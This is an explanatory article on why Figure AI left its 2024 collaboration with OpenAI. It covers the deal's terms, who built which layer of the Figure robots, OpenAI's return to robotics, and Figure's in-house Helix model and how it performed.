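# Figure AI's February 2025 exit from its OpenAI partnership

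## The 2024 agreement and the reasons given for ending it

On 4 February 2025, Brett Adcock, founder and chief executive of the humanoid-robot maker Figure AI, announced on X that Figure was leaving its eleven-month-old Collaboration Agreement with OpenAI. He cited an in-house breakthrough in robot AI and promised to show the result within 30 days.

Figure AI builds general-purpose humanoid robots with two legs, two arms and five-fingered hands for factories, warehouses and eventually homes. Adcock founded the company in 2022 and, according to McKay's *Humanoid Robot Startup, Figure, Raises $675M*, started it with a $100 million commitment. His background was in business. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) lists an online recruitment marketplace and Archer Aviation, which makes electric air taxis, among the companies he co-founded earlier. The robotics expertise came from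 the people he hired. IEEE's *Figure Promises First General-Purpose Humanoid Robot* counted more than 40 engineers in about the first year, from places such as Boston Dynamics, Tesla and Waymo.

Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts through a physical body such as a robot. A large language model (LLM) learns from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language; a vision-language model (VLM) also takes in images. Neither can move a robot by itself, so another system has to turn an instruction such as "hand over the apple" into motor commands and issue new ones many times a second. The number of commands issued per second is the control rate, measured in hertz (Hz). A system is end-to-end when learned networks handle everything from sensor input to motor commands, without hand-written steps in between. Vertical integration means that one company makes the successive parts of a product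 itself, here the robot's body and its AI, instead of buying them.

### The deal of February 2024

On 29 February 2024 Figure (2024) announced in one press release that it had raised $675 million at a valuation of $2.6 billion and had signed the Collaboration Agreement with OpenAI. The investors included OpenAI's venture fund, Microsoft, Nvidia and Jeff Bezos. The fund's shareholding was separate from the Collaboration Agreement, which was a development contract, and Adcock's post a year later was about the contract.

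OpenAI provided a tiny part of the money in Figure's funding round. Gurman and Tan (2024), in *Jeff Bezos and Nvidia join OpenAI and Microsoft*, reported that it was investing $5 million, against $100 million from Bezos, $95 million from Microsoft and $50 million from Nvidia. Their figures came from unnamed people with knowledge of the deal a few days before it was signed, so the final amounts may differ a little. At a $2.6 billion valuation, $5 million buys about 0.2 percent of the company, so later coverage that called OpenAI a major investor was wrong about the size of its stake. OpenAI's name was worth more to Figure than its money, since OpenAI and Microsoft began the round as lead investors and helped attract the others. Figure set out to raise $500 million and ended up with $675 million. Gurman and Tan also reported that OpenAI had considered buying Figure.

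Including the $70 million from May 2023, Figure had raised about $745 million in outside money by the time of the split. This is consistent with the $1.75 billion total in Sacra's *Figure AI*, which includes a round of more than $1 billion in September 2025.

The published purpose of the Collaboration Agreement was to develop "next generation AI models for humanoid robots". Figure expected these models to speed up its commercial plans "by enhancing the capabilities of humanoid robots to process and reason from language". The stated focus was language, and Figure did not announce that OpenAI would teach its robots to walk or grasp. O'Brien (2024), in *OpenAI wants to implant its ChatGPT-style tech into humanoid robots*, expected OpenAI to build specialised models for Figure from its existing ones, such as its GPT language models, the image generator DALL-E and the video generator Sora.

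Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product and partnerships, spoke for the company in the announcement. "We've always planned to come back to robotics," he said, adding that OpenAI was "blown away by Figure's progress to date". OpenAI hoped to learn with Figure what humanoids could do when they ran on "highly capable multimodal models", which handle several kinds of input, such as text, images and sound. Adcock called the partnership a "huge milestone for robotics", OODAloop reported that week.

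### Who made what in Figure 01

Figure could already make a robot move before it partnered with OpenAI, whose models added to that ability. In January 2024, Figure showed its first robot, Figure 01, making coffee using only neural networks trained on imagery, as VentureBeat noted when the deal was announced.

The first joint result was a video that Figure released on 13 March 2024, less than two weeks after announcing the agreement. In it, the Figure 01 robot stands behind a table and a man asks what it sees. After a few seconds, a synthetic voice lists a red apple on a plate, a drying rack with cups and a plate, and the man himself with a hand on the table. He asks for something to eat, and the robot hands him the apple. He then tips some crumpled rubbish onto the table and asks the robot to explain its choice while it clears up. As it puts the paper back in the bin, the robot answers that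 the apple was the only edible thing it could offer. It then puts the cup and plate in the rack.

From what Adcock and Figure published about the system, one exchange runs like this:

1. Speech and camera images go into a model from OpenAI. Adcock described it as "a large vision-language model (VLM) trained by OpenAI", and New Atlas' *GPT-enhanced humanoid speaks and reasons as it works* credited OpenAI with the understanding of spoken words too. The model works from the whole conversation so far, so it can answer a question about something the robot did earlier.
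2. The model produces the spoken reply and chooses a behaviour. With an apple and some crockery in view and a request for food, it settles on handing over the apple. This is a plan in outline. It contains no path for the hand.
3. Figure's own networks carry out the behaviour. They take in images from the robot's cameras at 10 Hz and put out movement commands at 200 Hz. Each command has 24 values, covering wrist poses and finger joint angles.
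4. A whole-body controller keeps the robot stable and balanced while the arms work. Babi (2024), who posted a description of the architecture on Telegram the next day, gave this as a separate layer.

The rates explain why the work was split this way. At 200 Hz, a new command goes out every 5 milliseconds, but a new image arrives only every 100 milliseconds, so each image has to serve for 20 commands. If a model takes three seconds to reply, 600 commands go out before it does. It can occasionally select what the hands should do next, but it is too slow to steer them. Figure described the same split in its post about the video, reproduced in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI ChatGPT + Robot = Figure 01*, with OpenAI providing "high-level visual and language intelligence" and Figure providing "fast, low-level, dexterous robot actions."

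It is harder to judge how good the demonstration was, because outsiders had only the video. Adcock said that Figure had filmed it at normal speed in one continuous shot, with no teleoperation (a person steering the robot remotely). TechRadar's *Forget Sora, this is the AI video that will blow your mind* pointed out that this could have been the robot's hundredth run through the routine. Live Science's *AI-powered humanoid robot can serve you food, stack the dishes* was also sceptical, noting the "uh" and the repeated "I" in the robot's speech. VentureBeat could not establish whether the OpenAI model was a version of GPT-4 or something new, and asked OpenAI for details.

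Rehearsal would make the robot seem more fluent than it was, but it would not change which company built which layer. Figure's account of that division is fairly good evidence, because in March 2024 the company was promoting its partnership with OpenAI and had good reason to emphasize OpenAI's contribution, yet it still credited the robot's movement to its own work.

### What OpenAI's models did in Figure 02

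Figure unveiled its second robot, Figure 02, on 6 August 2024. According to *Figure 02 humanoid robot is ready to get to work* (Oitzman, 2024), the robot could hold a spoken conversation through microphones and speakers connected to "custom AI models trained in partnership with OpenAI". *Figure Unveils Next-Gen Conversational Humanoid Robot With 3x AI Computing* (Martin), a post for the chipmaker Nvidia, also links the robot's conversation to the OpenAI partnership, but links its ability to pick up and place objects to its new hands and cameras and to perception models trained on synthetic data from Nvidia's simulator.

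The robot also carried an onboard VLM for quick visual reasoning, but it is unclear who made it. Metrology News' *Second-Generation Humanoid Sets New Standards in AI and Robotics*, which follows Figure's announcement closely, lists speech and the VLM separately and names OpenAI only under speech. Popular Science's *Figure says its new humanoid robot can chat and learn* attributes both to OpenAI. The magazine may have known more than Figure announced, or it may have assumed that the arrangement from Figure 01 still applied. If the onboard VLM was Figure's own, Figure had begun to replace OpenAI's vision work six months before Adcock's post.

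The launch video also showed several robots at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, carrying sections of car frame between stations and setting them in place. Popular Science found the tasks little different from those of the earlier model. A robot can do that kind of job without anyone talking to it. One promotional clip is thin evidence, but it suggests that Figure's robots did not need OpenAI's language technology to do useful factory work at that point.

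### The posts of February 2025

"Today, I made the decision to leave our Collaboration Agreement with OpenAI," Adcock wrote on 4 February 2025, in the text that ForkLog reproduces. He cited a breakthrough in "fully end-to-end robot AI" that Figure had developed "entirely in-house", and promised that within 30 days the company would show "something no one has ever seen on a humanoid". Heise's *Intelligent humanoid robots* reported that Adcock did not want to reveal any details about the decision.

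Adcock had already used "end-to-end" for the March 2024 video, in which OpenAI's model passed a plan to Figure's networks, so the new part of his claim must be "fully" and "in-house". Most likely, Figure had started training the language-and-vision layer and the movement layer together, which a company can hardly do when a partner controls one of them. Helix, which Figure showed about two weeks later, supports this reading. It is a vision-language-action model (one that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements) with its own onboard vision-language part, and Figure described its two halves as "trained end-to-end to communicate".

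Adcock gave fuller reasons in an interview with the news site TechCrunch and in a follow-up post on X. The Decoder's *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI* (2025) quotes both. Adcock made four claims, which do not all support the same explanation.

The main reason Adcock gave in the interview was integration. He told TechCrunch that to make embodied AI work at scale in the real world, "you have to vertically integrate robot AI", and added, "We can't outsource AI for the same reason we can't outsource our hardware." He was claiming that a model has to fit one particular body, including its cameras, joints and delays, and that an outside supplier cannot achieve that fit. He did not say what had gone wrong with OpenAI's models in practice. The comparison with hardware is also loose, because Figure outsourced some of its hardware. It made its own motors for Figure 02, but the robot's processors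 came from Nvidia, and Figure had announced in 2024 that it would train its AI on Microsoft's cloud. The comparison therefore leaves open which parts need to be made in-house.

Adcock also said that embodied AI was not OpenAI's main focus. This was fair in early 2025, as OpenAI's main product was a chatbot and it had closed its first robotics group in October 2020. The complaint is odd, though, because OpenAI's role in the partnership was to supply language and vision, which it did focus on. It makes more sense if Figure had come to want a partner that would build models around the robot, which went beyond the 2024 division of labour.

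The follow-up post gave a different reason. Adcock wrote that LLMs were "getting smarter yet more commoditized" and had "quickly become the smallest piece of the puzzle". A commoditized product is one that many sellers offer at similar quality. Babi had said nearly the same thing on Telegram eleven months earlier, arguing that the impressive part of Figure 01 was the architecture and that another model could replace OpenAI's. Neither offered a test of this claim, but the robot's design makes it plausible. If the language model passes only a choice of behaviour to the movement networks, any model that chooses sensibly will do.

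The commodity claim is in tension with the argument from integration. If language models are interchangeable, Figure could keep renting one from OpenAI or anyone else without harm. The integration argument implies that it could not, because the language model is part of a system that has to be built for the robot's body from top to bottom. A company might reconcile the two by treating a general pretrained model as cheap raw material and the training that ties it to the robot as the valuable part, but Adcock did not spell this out. On its own, the commodity claim supports shopping around for a model rather than building one in-house.

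The follow-up post's remaining claim was that the much harder part was "designing new AI models that allow for high rate robot control". Figure's record supports this claim better than it supports the others, since the 200 Hz networks were Figure's own from the start and OpenAI had no announced part in them. The record also shows how little Figure was giving up. The Decoder reported that Figure would stop using OpenAI's models for vision and speech, which formed the upper layer of the 2024 system, while the layer that moved the hands stayed in place. Adcock, who had called the OpenAI partnership a huge milestone less than a year earlier, concluded that in-house models made outside AI partnerships "not just cumbersome but ultimately irrelevant to our success".

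The difficulty of high-rate control explains why Figure could do without OpenAI, but not why it wanted to, since a company can do the hard part itself and still buy the easy part. Of the four claims, only the one about integration explains why Figure wanted to leave, and Adcock gave the least detail about it.

The claim about control also looks weaker now than it did in early 2025, when most researchers would have agreed that language models were too slow to run a robot directly. By September 2026, Isola (2026) judged in *Robot-Use Agents* that such limits were "starting to melt away". Two months later, OpenAI disbanded its robotics team as its general-purpose models began to run robots, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*. These later developments don't show that Adcock was wrong about the models of February 2025.

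### What the companies did not disclose

The text of the Collaboration Agreement is not public. O'Brien reported at the time that the companies had not disclosed its financial terms. Figure did not state in its press release how long the agreement would last, whether it was exclusive, or who would own the resulting models.

These gaps limit what anyone can conclude about the exit. Adcock wrote of a decision to leave, which suggests that Figure ended the agreement early. But the agreement was three weeks short of its first anniversary, and if it ran for a year at a time, Figure may simply have declined to renew. Exclusivity matters because OpenAI had also backed another humanoid maker, Norway's 1X, and it is unknown whether Figure had any promise that OpenAI would not build similar models for a rival. It is also unknown whether Figure paid OpenAI for its work, which would help show whether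 "cumbersome" referred partly to cost.

The Decoder's report quotes Adcock throughout and includes no comment from OpenAI, so the claim that Figure made the decision alone, and for technical reasons, rests on Adcock's word. The Decoder also raised the possibility, which Adcock left out of his posts, that OpenAI could become Figure's competitor, since it was rebuilding its robotics team and planned to develop hardware.

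## OpenAI's own robot plans and the question of competition

OpenAI had worked on robots years before it partnered with Figure, but had given up. By February 2025 it was showing signs of returning to robotics. Adcock didn't mention this in his posts at the time, but later gave it as one of his reasons for ending the partnership.

### The robot hand and the closure of 2020

OpenAI's best-known robotics project was Dactyl, a human-like robotic hand that learned in simulation to handle objects. In October 2019 OpenAI showed the hand solving a Rubik's Cube. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and a neural network moved the fingers. With the hardest scrambles, the hand succeeded only about one time in five. OpenAI had therefore done its own research on fine motor control, which it left to Figure in 2024. OpenAI's current robotics work builds on Dactyl, according to the news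 site bdnews24's *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* (2026).

OpenAI closed the robotics team in October 2020 but did not make this public until July 2021. That is probably why humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot* dates the end of the project to 2021.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the closure on Bill Gates's podcast in early 2024, shortly before the Figure deal. "We started robots too early," he said, and complained that "bad simulators and breaking tendons" had distracted the company from its other work (Fortune, 2024). A network trained in simulation also learns the simulator's mistakes. The tendons were the cables that pulled the hand's fingers. Altman said OpenAI had realised that it needed "intelligence and cognition" first and could adapt them to a body later.

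According to humanoid.guide, Forbes reported that a shortage of data also contributed to OpenAI's decision to close its robotics team. *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026) compared the closure to Altman's later decision to drop the video generator Sora and use its computing power for coding, saying the same approach had "killed robotics after GPT-3". OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model, a few months before the robotics team closed. These explanations are compatible, since robotics was progressing slowly while language models were starting to produce results.

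OpenAI's statements all make the closure of its robotics project look like a postponement. Altman told Gates that OpenAI had put the project "on hold" and was now starting to invest in promising robot hardware. A few weeks later, Peter Welinder said in Figure's press release that OpenAI had always planned to return to robotics. Adcock therefore knew from the start that his partner was interested in robots. If anything about OpenAI's plans surprised him, it can only have been that OpenAI wanted to build a humanoid itself.

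### Signs of a return before the split

OpenAI first returned to robotics as an investor. It backed 1X in 2023, Figure in February 2024 and, in November 2024, Physical Intelligence, a startup that develops AI models for many kinds of robot. Maginative's *Figure AI Ends OpenAI Partnership to Focus on In-House Robot Intelligence* cited these investments as a reason losing Figure might matter little to OpenAI. The investments are weak evidence that OpenAI meant to compete, because a company that buys small stakes in several robotics startups may be planning its own robot or may want a share of whichever startup succeeds.

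OpenAI's hiring is better evidence of its own robot plans, because a company that only wants to supply software has little use for mechanical engineers. In November 2024, OpenAI hired Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led work on augmented-reality glasses at Meta, to run robotics and consumer hardware. The Information reported the next month that OpenAI had discussed building a humanoid. In January 2025, according to Maginative, OpenAI began recruiting for its first hardware robotics jobs. By the time of the split, media reports cited by ForkLog said OpenAI was working on a robot independently of Figure.

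OpenAI then filed the trademark application on 31 January 2025, four days before Adcock's post. Maginative noted that it mentioned "humanoid robots" with communication and learning functions. heise online's *OpenAI to boost development of smart humanoid robots* took the application and the job advertisements as signs that OpenAI presumably planned to return to robotics.

The application is much weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. The trademark is just the word "OPENAI" (trademarkregistration.app, 2025), so OpenAI was protecting its company name, not naming a robot. US law lets a company apply before it has anything to sell, as long as it declares a genuine intention to use the name on the goods it lists. The trademark office won't register the name for those goods until the company shows that it is using the name on them. Companies therefore have good reason to list anything they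 might plausibly make, and they lose little if they never make it. OpenAI's list also included headphones, smartwatches, phone cases and smart jewellery, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s new trademark application hints at humanoid robots, smart jewelry, and more* (2025), which pointed out that companies file for trademarks all the time. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files Trademark Application for Hardware, Robots and AI Chips* relayed TechCrunch's view that some of the products might come soon and others were more speculative.

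The trademark application shows that OpenAI wanted to keep humanoids open as a possible product, but not that it had a prototype, a budget or a launch date. The application was still pending in July 2025, when the trademark office sent a "non-final action", a letter raising problems that the applicant has to answer.

The news of the trademark application could at most have affected when Adcock left, and the timing does look suggestive: TechCrunch's story appeared on Monday 3 February, and Adcock announced the exit the next day. The application cannot have prompted Figure to build its own AI. According to Mossalgue, in *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software*, Figure showed Helix about two weeks after Adcock's post and said it had trained the model on about 500 hours of teleoperated behaviour. Figure could hardly have recorded that data, trained the model and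 got it working on robots in under three weeks. The earlier signs are harder to rule out as a cause, because Figure may have started on Helix after it first suspected that OpenAI wanted to build robots.

### Adcock's later account

In the spring of 2026, when Figure was valued at $39 billion, Adcock described the split more bluntly in Sourcery's interview *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure*. The approximate date is based on the interview's mentions of record production in March and a target for May. Adcock said that Figure's own model designers "were running circles around OpenAI" and that "We were just way better at this." He said he thought OpenAI had also developed "some interest" in robotics while it watched Figure at work. He ended with "And so I fired him", apparently meaning Altman.

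Business Insider reported a more specific account, in which Adcock said OpenAI had contributed very little beyond its brand. He said he decided the partnership was over when OpenAI called to say it was pursuing humanoids itself.

In the Sourcery interview, Adcock says he thinks OpenAI was interested in robots. The phone call would be stronger evidence because it would have a date and another participant who could confirm or deny it. If it happened, it would also change the meaning of "I fired him". Adcock would still have ended the contract, but he would have done so after learning that OpenAI had decided to become a rival, rather than simply dropping a supplier for poor work.

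Much of the later account fits what Adcock said in February 2025, when he claimed an in-house breakthrough and called language models the smallest piece of the puzzle. "Way better at this" and "very little beyond its brand" make the same points more rudely. Sourcery adds that Figure's team had more than a decade of experience in robot learning, which Adcock contrasted with developing large language models. The contrast is fair for the OpenAI of 2024, which had broken up its robotics team more than three years earlier.

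Adcock's claim about OpenAI's contribution is too strong if it covers the whole partnership. In March 2024 he credited an OpenAI model with the vision and language in the Figure 01 video, which became famous because the robot talked. The claim is more believable if he meant only OpenAI's contribution to the robot's ability to do physical work.

The conflict is sharper over OpenAI's interest in robots. In February 2025, Adcock gave OpenAI's lack of focus on embodied AI as a reason for the split, ForkLog reported. A year later, he complained that OpenAI was getting into robotics. Both could be true, because OpenAI could have had very few people working on robots and still have decided to hire more. But the complaints are opposite, and the first alone gave no reason to think of OpenAI as a rival.

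Adcock may have left the rivalry out of the announcement because he wanted to part on good terms, or because the agreement restricted what he could say about OpenAI's plans. Mentioning it would also have weakened his message, since a startup looks stronger saying it has built something better than saying its partner may soon compete with it. It is equally possible that competition was a minor worry in February 2025 and that Adcock gave it more weight in hindsight, after OpenAI's robotics work had become public. The 2026 interview was also publicity for Figure, and a story about outgrowing OpenAI makes the company look good.

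Sourcery's article suggests that competition and integration could have been one problem, because working with an outside AI lab meant letting it see how Figure was solving robotics, just as OpenAI was becoming interested in the field. This is Sourcery's explanation and not a quotation from Adcock, but it makes sense. To fit a model closely to Figure's robot, OpenAI would have needed details of its sensors and joints and recordings of its failures, which would also help OpenAI build its own robot. On this view, Figure could tolerate a supplier that provided a general model for speech and vision, but not one that helped design the whole system. How serious the danger was depends on the data and ownership terms of the unpublished Collaboration Agreement.

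Adcock is the only source for the phone call, the comparison between the two teams' models, and the claim that OpenAI's plans influenced his decision. The hires and job advertisements support his account that OpenAI was moving towards robot hardware before he left, but they cannot show that he left because of it.

### What OpenAI has done since

According to bdnews24, OpenAI set up a humanoid robotics lab in 2025. 凤凰网's *奥尔特曼：OpenAI肯定会研发人形机器人* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, dates the founding of OpenAI's robotics division to 2026. The two may be describing different units. The earlier date would settle the question of competition only if OpenAI opened the lab, or decided to open it, before 4 February 2025. Kalinowski, the most visible of the pre-split hires, resigned in March 2026 over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon.

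On the Sources podcast, Altman said OpenAI would build a humanoid robot. Sources' *Trailer* announced the episode for 1 September 2026, while Mossalgue traces the same commitment to a TIME interview of 26 August. When the podcast's host asked whether OpenAI was developing humanoids or machines for data centres, Altman answered "Both", humanoid.guide reports, and added: "We will definitely do a humanoid. We will do other form factors as well." He argued for the human shape because people have designed the world around their own bodies. According to 凤凰网, he did not expect humanoids to go straight into ordinary homes and preferred to start with industrial work such as building and maintaining data centres. His long-term goal was a robot for every person.

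Altman has been less definite about dates. "I think we'll have a cool demo in 2027," he said, in remarks that bdnews24 attributes to the podcast and to comments to Fortune. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, dates her hour-long conversation with him for Fortune to Friday 11 September. Altman also expected humanoids to take several more years to become common on the streets. He would not describe the robot's body, which he considered less important than its "brain". *OpenAI Is Building A Humanoid Robot* (Parvez, 2026) also reports him saying that the brain was harder to create.

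The job advertisements show that OpenAI was serious about robot hardware too. Forbes counted 19 open robotics positions in San Francisco, according to humanoid.guide. Four of them concerned actuators, the units of motor, gearing and sensors that move a robot's joints. One engineer was to design actuators with high torque for their weight or size and work with manufacturers to get them ready for production. A company that planned to put its AI into other firms' robots would not need to design actuators. By 20 October bdnews24 counted 27 vacancies, some of them for manufacturing hardware at scale. Mossalgue describes another post managing the facilities, operators and equipment that collect training data. She warns that such advertisements do not establish how large the programme is or whether it has improved any model. According to the Forbes report, OpenAI had disclosed no prototype, delivery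 schedule, production target or manufacturing partner.

OpenAI's decision to disband its robotics team in November 2026 fits Altman's view that a robot's brain matters most. OpenAI could still build a humanoid with its hardware staff in other teams, but the decision makes the 2027 demonstration less certain than it was in September.

OpenAI may also still own a small part of Figure. Ending the Collaboration Agreement did not cancel the shares that its startup fund bought in 2024. Figure is private and does not publish its list of shareholders, so it is unclear whether the fund has kept them. Sourcery's list of Figure's current backers omits OpenAI, but it includes only a few prominent names. Figure's valuation has risen fifteenfold since the 2024 round. If the fund invested the reported $5 million and sold nothing, its stake would be worth at most about $75 million, and somewhat less after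 dilution from new shares. That would be far too little to stop a company of OpenAI's size from competing with Figure.

OpenAI's 2026 announcements make it a declared competitor of Figure, but they are poor evidence of what it intended in February 2025. Nineteen months passed between Adcock's post and the Sources podcast, and the split may have changed OpenAI's plans, since a company that loses its humanoid partner has more reason to build a humanoid. The rise in Figure's valuation may also have changed them by showing how much investors would pay for a humanoid company. OpenAI closed one robotics team in 2020, built up a second and disbanded that one in 2026, so its position on robotics in one year is not a good guide to its position in another. A record of when OpenAI approved its new robotics lab would be much better evidence of its intentions in February 2025 than a humanoid shown on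 stage in 2027.

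## Helix, the model that Figure built instead

Adcock had promised to show a result within 30 days, and Figure did so in 16. On 20 February 2025 the company released several videos and a technical post, *Helix*, about the model that replaced OpenAI's. All the numbers in the post come from Figure.

### From an instruction to a movement

Helix consists of two neural networks that run at different speeds. Figure calls the slow one System 2 and the fast one System 1, borrowing psychologists' names for deliberate and automatic thinking.

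In one of the videos, someone tells the robot to "Pick up the desert item". System 2, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, takes in those words, an image from the robot's camera and the current positions of the wrists and fingers. It condenses them into a list of numbers, called a latent vector, and puts it in memory shared with System 1. System 1 has learned to act on this vector, though a person could not read it as a sentence. System 2 updates the vector seven to nine times a second.

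System 1 is much smaller, at 80 million parameters. It combines the newest vector with the newest camera image and sends commands 200 times a second. These commands control 35 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, in the wrists, fingers, torso and head, but not the legs. System 1 also estimates how much of the task is complete, so that the robot can stop when it is done. In the video, the robot picks up a toy cactus with whichever hand is closer. Each network runs on its own low-power graphics processor inside the robot.

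Another vision-language model wrote a matching instruction for each training clip from the roughly 500 hours of teleoperation. Figure then trained the two networks together. Whenever System 1's movement differed from the human operator's, the training procedure corrected System 1 and, through the vector, System 2. Figure had described no way for the 2024 robot's movement errors to improve OpenAI's model.

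### What the timing rules out

A robot running Helix needs a new command every 5 milliseconds, as the 2024 robot did. System 2 updates every 111 to 143 milliseconds, so System 1 issues 22 to 29 commands per update. If System 2 ran on a remote server and took half a second to reply, 100 commands would come due before its answer arrived.

If the robot is reaching for a package on a conveyor moving at 20 centimetres a second, the package travels 1 millimetre between two commands. It travels 10 centimetres while the robot waits for the server, so a hand aimed at its old position will miss.

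However, the network does not have to run again for every command. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, a post from the following week, explained that System 1 outputs "chunks", short series of commands that the robot carries out at 200 Hz. A remote model could also send half a second of movement at once, but the robot could not adjust that movement if something changed in the meantime. That may be fine for picking up a box on a shelf, but it does not work if the box is moving.

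A remote chatbot is too slow to control the joints of a robot that has to react quickly. An outside supplier's model could still be fast enough, because the delay depends on the model's size and where it runs, not on who trained it. If OpenAI had licensed Figure a model of System 2's size to run on the robot, that model could have been just as fast.

### What "in-house" meant

Helix included an outside model from the start. Figure built System 2 on an open-weight vision-language model already trained on internet data. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. Figure did not name the model it used.

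Figure recorded the robot data, designed System 1 and did the training that joined the two networks. The general knowledge that connects "desert" with a cactus almost certainly came from the model Figure downloaded. Adcock's phrase "built entirely in-house", which Gadget Review's *Figure Unveils Helix* repeated when Helix came out, therefore can't mean that Figure made everything from scratch.

Open weights also let Figure train the two networks together, which it could not have done with a model it could reach only through a supplier's servers. OpenAI did not release the weights of its leading models, and it is not known whether it made an exception for Figure. Helix supports a narrower version of Adcock's integration argument, that a robot maker needs to control the model's weights but does not need to have produced the model itself.

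In September 2026, Figure came closer to building Helix entirely in-house. It trained Helix 2.5 from random starting weights on its own recordings of human behaviour, whereas the previous version, Helix 02, had started from an existing vision-language model, according to the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026).

### Whether it was a breakthrough

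The basic ideas in Helix predated it, although Figure introduced the model as "a series of firsts" and called its two-speed design the first of its kind. Google DeepMind's RT-2 used a vision-language model to generate robot actions in 2023, and Physical Intelligence's π0 produced smooth, continuous movements for two-armed robots in October 2024. HiRT, an academic system from the same month, had the same core design as Helix, pairing a slow vision-language model with a fast control network that worked from the slow model's latest output.

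Figure's networks had already reached 200 Hz in 2024, but Helix seems to have been the first vision-language-action model to control a humanoid's whole upper body, down to the individual fingers, at that speed and on the robot's own processors. *GR00T N1* (2025), an open humanoid model from Nvidia with the same division into System 1 and System 2, came out on 18 March, less than four weeks after Helix. Nvidia could hardly have copied the design in that time, so more than one group was probably converging on it.

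One video showed two robots, both running the same weights, putting away groceries that neither had handled in training. Figure says each robot got an instruction in words, such as to hand the bag of cookies to the robot on its right, or to take the bag from the robot on its left and put it in the drawer. The robots therefore did not have to work out who should do what, though Gadget Review described their cooperation as seemingly "telepathic". The skill lay in the handover, which required each robot to adjust quickly to the other's moving hand.

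Figure also wrote that its robots had picked up thousands of unfamiliar household objects in "systematic testing". It didn't say how many attempts the robots made or how many failed, so readers can't calculate the success rate. It also published no comparison with another model on the same objects. *A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* used a better method, comparing robot models trained on many tasks with single-task models in blind, randomized trials, which keep the testers' expectations from influencing the result.

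"Breakthrough" is a defensible word for what Figure's engineers got one humanoid to do, but it is too strong for Helix's design. Figure didn't publish the measurements needed to judge how reliable the result was.

### Sorting packages

A week later, Figure reported its first performance numbers for Helix, from a test on a conveyor. It had trained System 1 to pick up packages and turn their shipping labels the right way for a scanner, using only 8 hours of selected demonstrations. Leaving out slow and failed demonstrations raised throughput by 40 percent, even though it cut the training data by a third. Adding a second camera view for judging depth raised throughput by 60 percent. Figure could also make the robot move faster than its human teachers by shortening each chunk of commands. This helped until the speed increase reached about 50 percent, when the movements became too imprecise.

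These experiments are useful to an engineer, but they all measure throughput relative to the demonstrations or another version of Helix. A customer would want to know how many packages the robot sorts in an hour and how many it gets wrong.

In mid-2025, Figure released package-sorting results. After 60 hours of demonstrations, the robot took just over four seconds per package, according to Futurism's *Sorting Packages*, and it placed 94.4 percent of labels correctly, according to Xataka On's *After Working Alone for an Hour, the Figure 02 Robot Can Retain*. Both articles relay the company's own numbers. At those rates, a robot would handle a little under 900 packages an hour and leave about 50 of them facing the wrong way.

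### The BMW factory

BMW is the only customer that has publicly confirmed substantial work by Figure's robots, and that work began before Helix existed. CollisionWeek's *BMW Successfully Tests Humanoid Robots at South Carolina Manufacturing Plant* (2024) relays BMW's account of a several-week trial in which a Figure 02 placed sheet-metal parts into fixtures for assembly.

In April 2025 Fortune questioned whether Adcock was exaggerating the project. He had spoken of a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations, but BMW told the magazine that only one robot was working at a time, loading parts in the body shop. Adcock publicly rejected the article.

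Figure's later totals fit BMW's description better than Adcock's. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of operation and 90,000 loaded parts over an 11-month deployment, with ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. Those hours amount to 125 shifts, or 25 working weeks for one robot, and Figure wrote of "six months of daily runtime". Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that the pilot used two robots. Two robots working full shifts side by side would have reached the total in about three months, though they could have taken turns.

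The robot loaded three parts per cycle, so the totals imply 30,000 cycles for the 90,000 parts, at an average of roughly 150 seconds each. BMW's process required 84-second cycles. The average may include waiting for the production line, so it does not prove that the robot was too slow. Figure published targets of more than 99 percent correct placement per shift and no human interventions, but not the rates that the robots achieved. It named the forearm as the component that failed most often.

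BMW was satisfied enough to continue. Ulrich Wieland, a vice president at BMW Manufacturing, told Automotive Manufacturing Solutions in *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW* that the company had "successfully completed" the pilot and was looking forward to using the newer Figure 03 in logistics. That is the best outside evidence that Figure's robots can do paid factory work, but it is poor evidence about Helix, because Figure's account of the deployment credits hand-eye coordination algorithms and calibration tools and doesn't mention the model.

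### Helix 02 and the livestream

In January 2026 Figure extended the model to the legs. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third network, System 0, which keeps the robot balanced and has only 10 million parameters. It runs at 1,000 Hz, so it issues five motor commands for each target it gets from System 1. Figure trained it in simulation to imitate more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. System 1 now controlled the whole body and also used data from palm cameras and fingertip pressure sensors.

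System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, which casts doubt on Adcock's claim that the February 2025 system was "fully end-to-end". If conventional code was still turning Helix's targets into motor commands until 2026, the learned part of the system did not control the motors directly.

The main demonstration was a four-minute video in which a robot walked around a kitchen, unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a sequence of 61 actions. It closed a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. Figure stated that nobody steered the robot or intervened. The company did not disclose how many attempts this took, so the video shows that the robot can complete the sequence, but not how often it succeeds.

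In May 2026 Figure livestreamed a group of robots sorting packages with Helix 02. Adcock had planned for 8 hours, but the stream went on for most of a week. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* relayed a count of more than 38,000 packages after 30 hours, or one every 2.8 seconds across the group. If only one robot was sorting at a time, this was clearly faster than in mid-2025.

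A livestream is better evidence than an edited clip because viewers can see stoppages and dropped packages as they happen. But they can't see whether someone off camera is steering the robots, and it was Figure that said there was no teleoperation. Adcock wrote that the robots had run for 24 hours "without failure", but a package count doesn't show how many barcodes ended up facing the wrong way.

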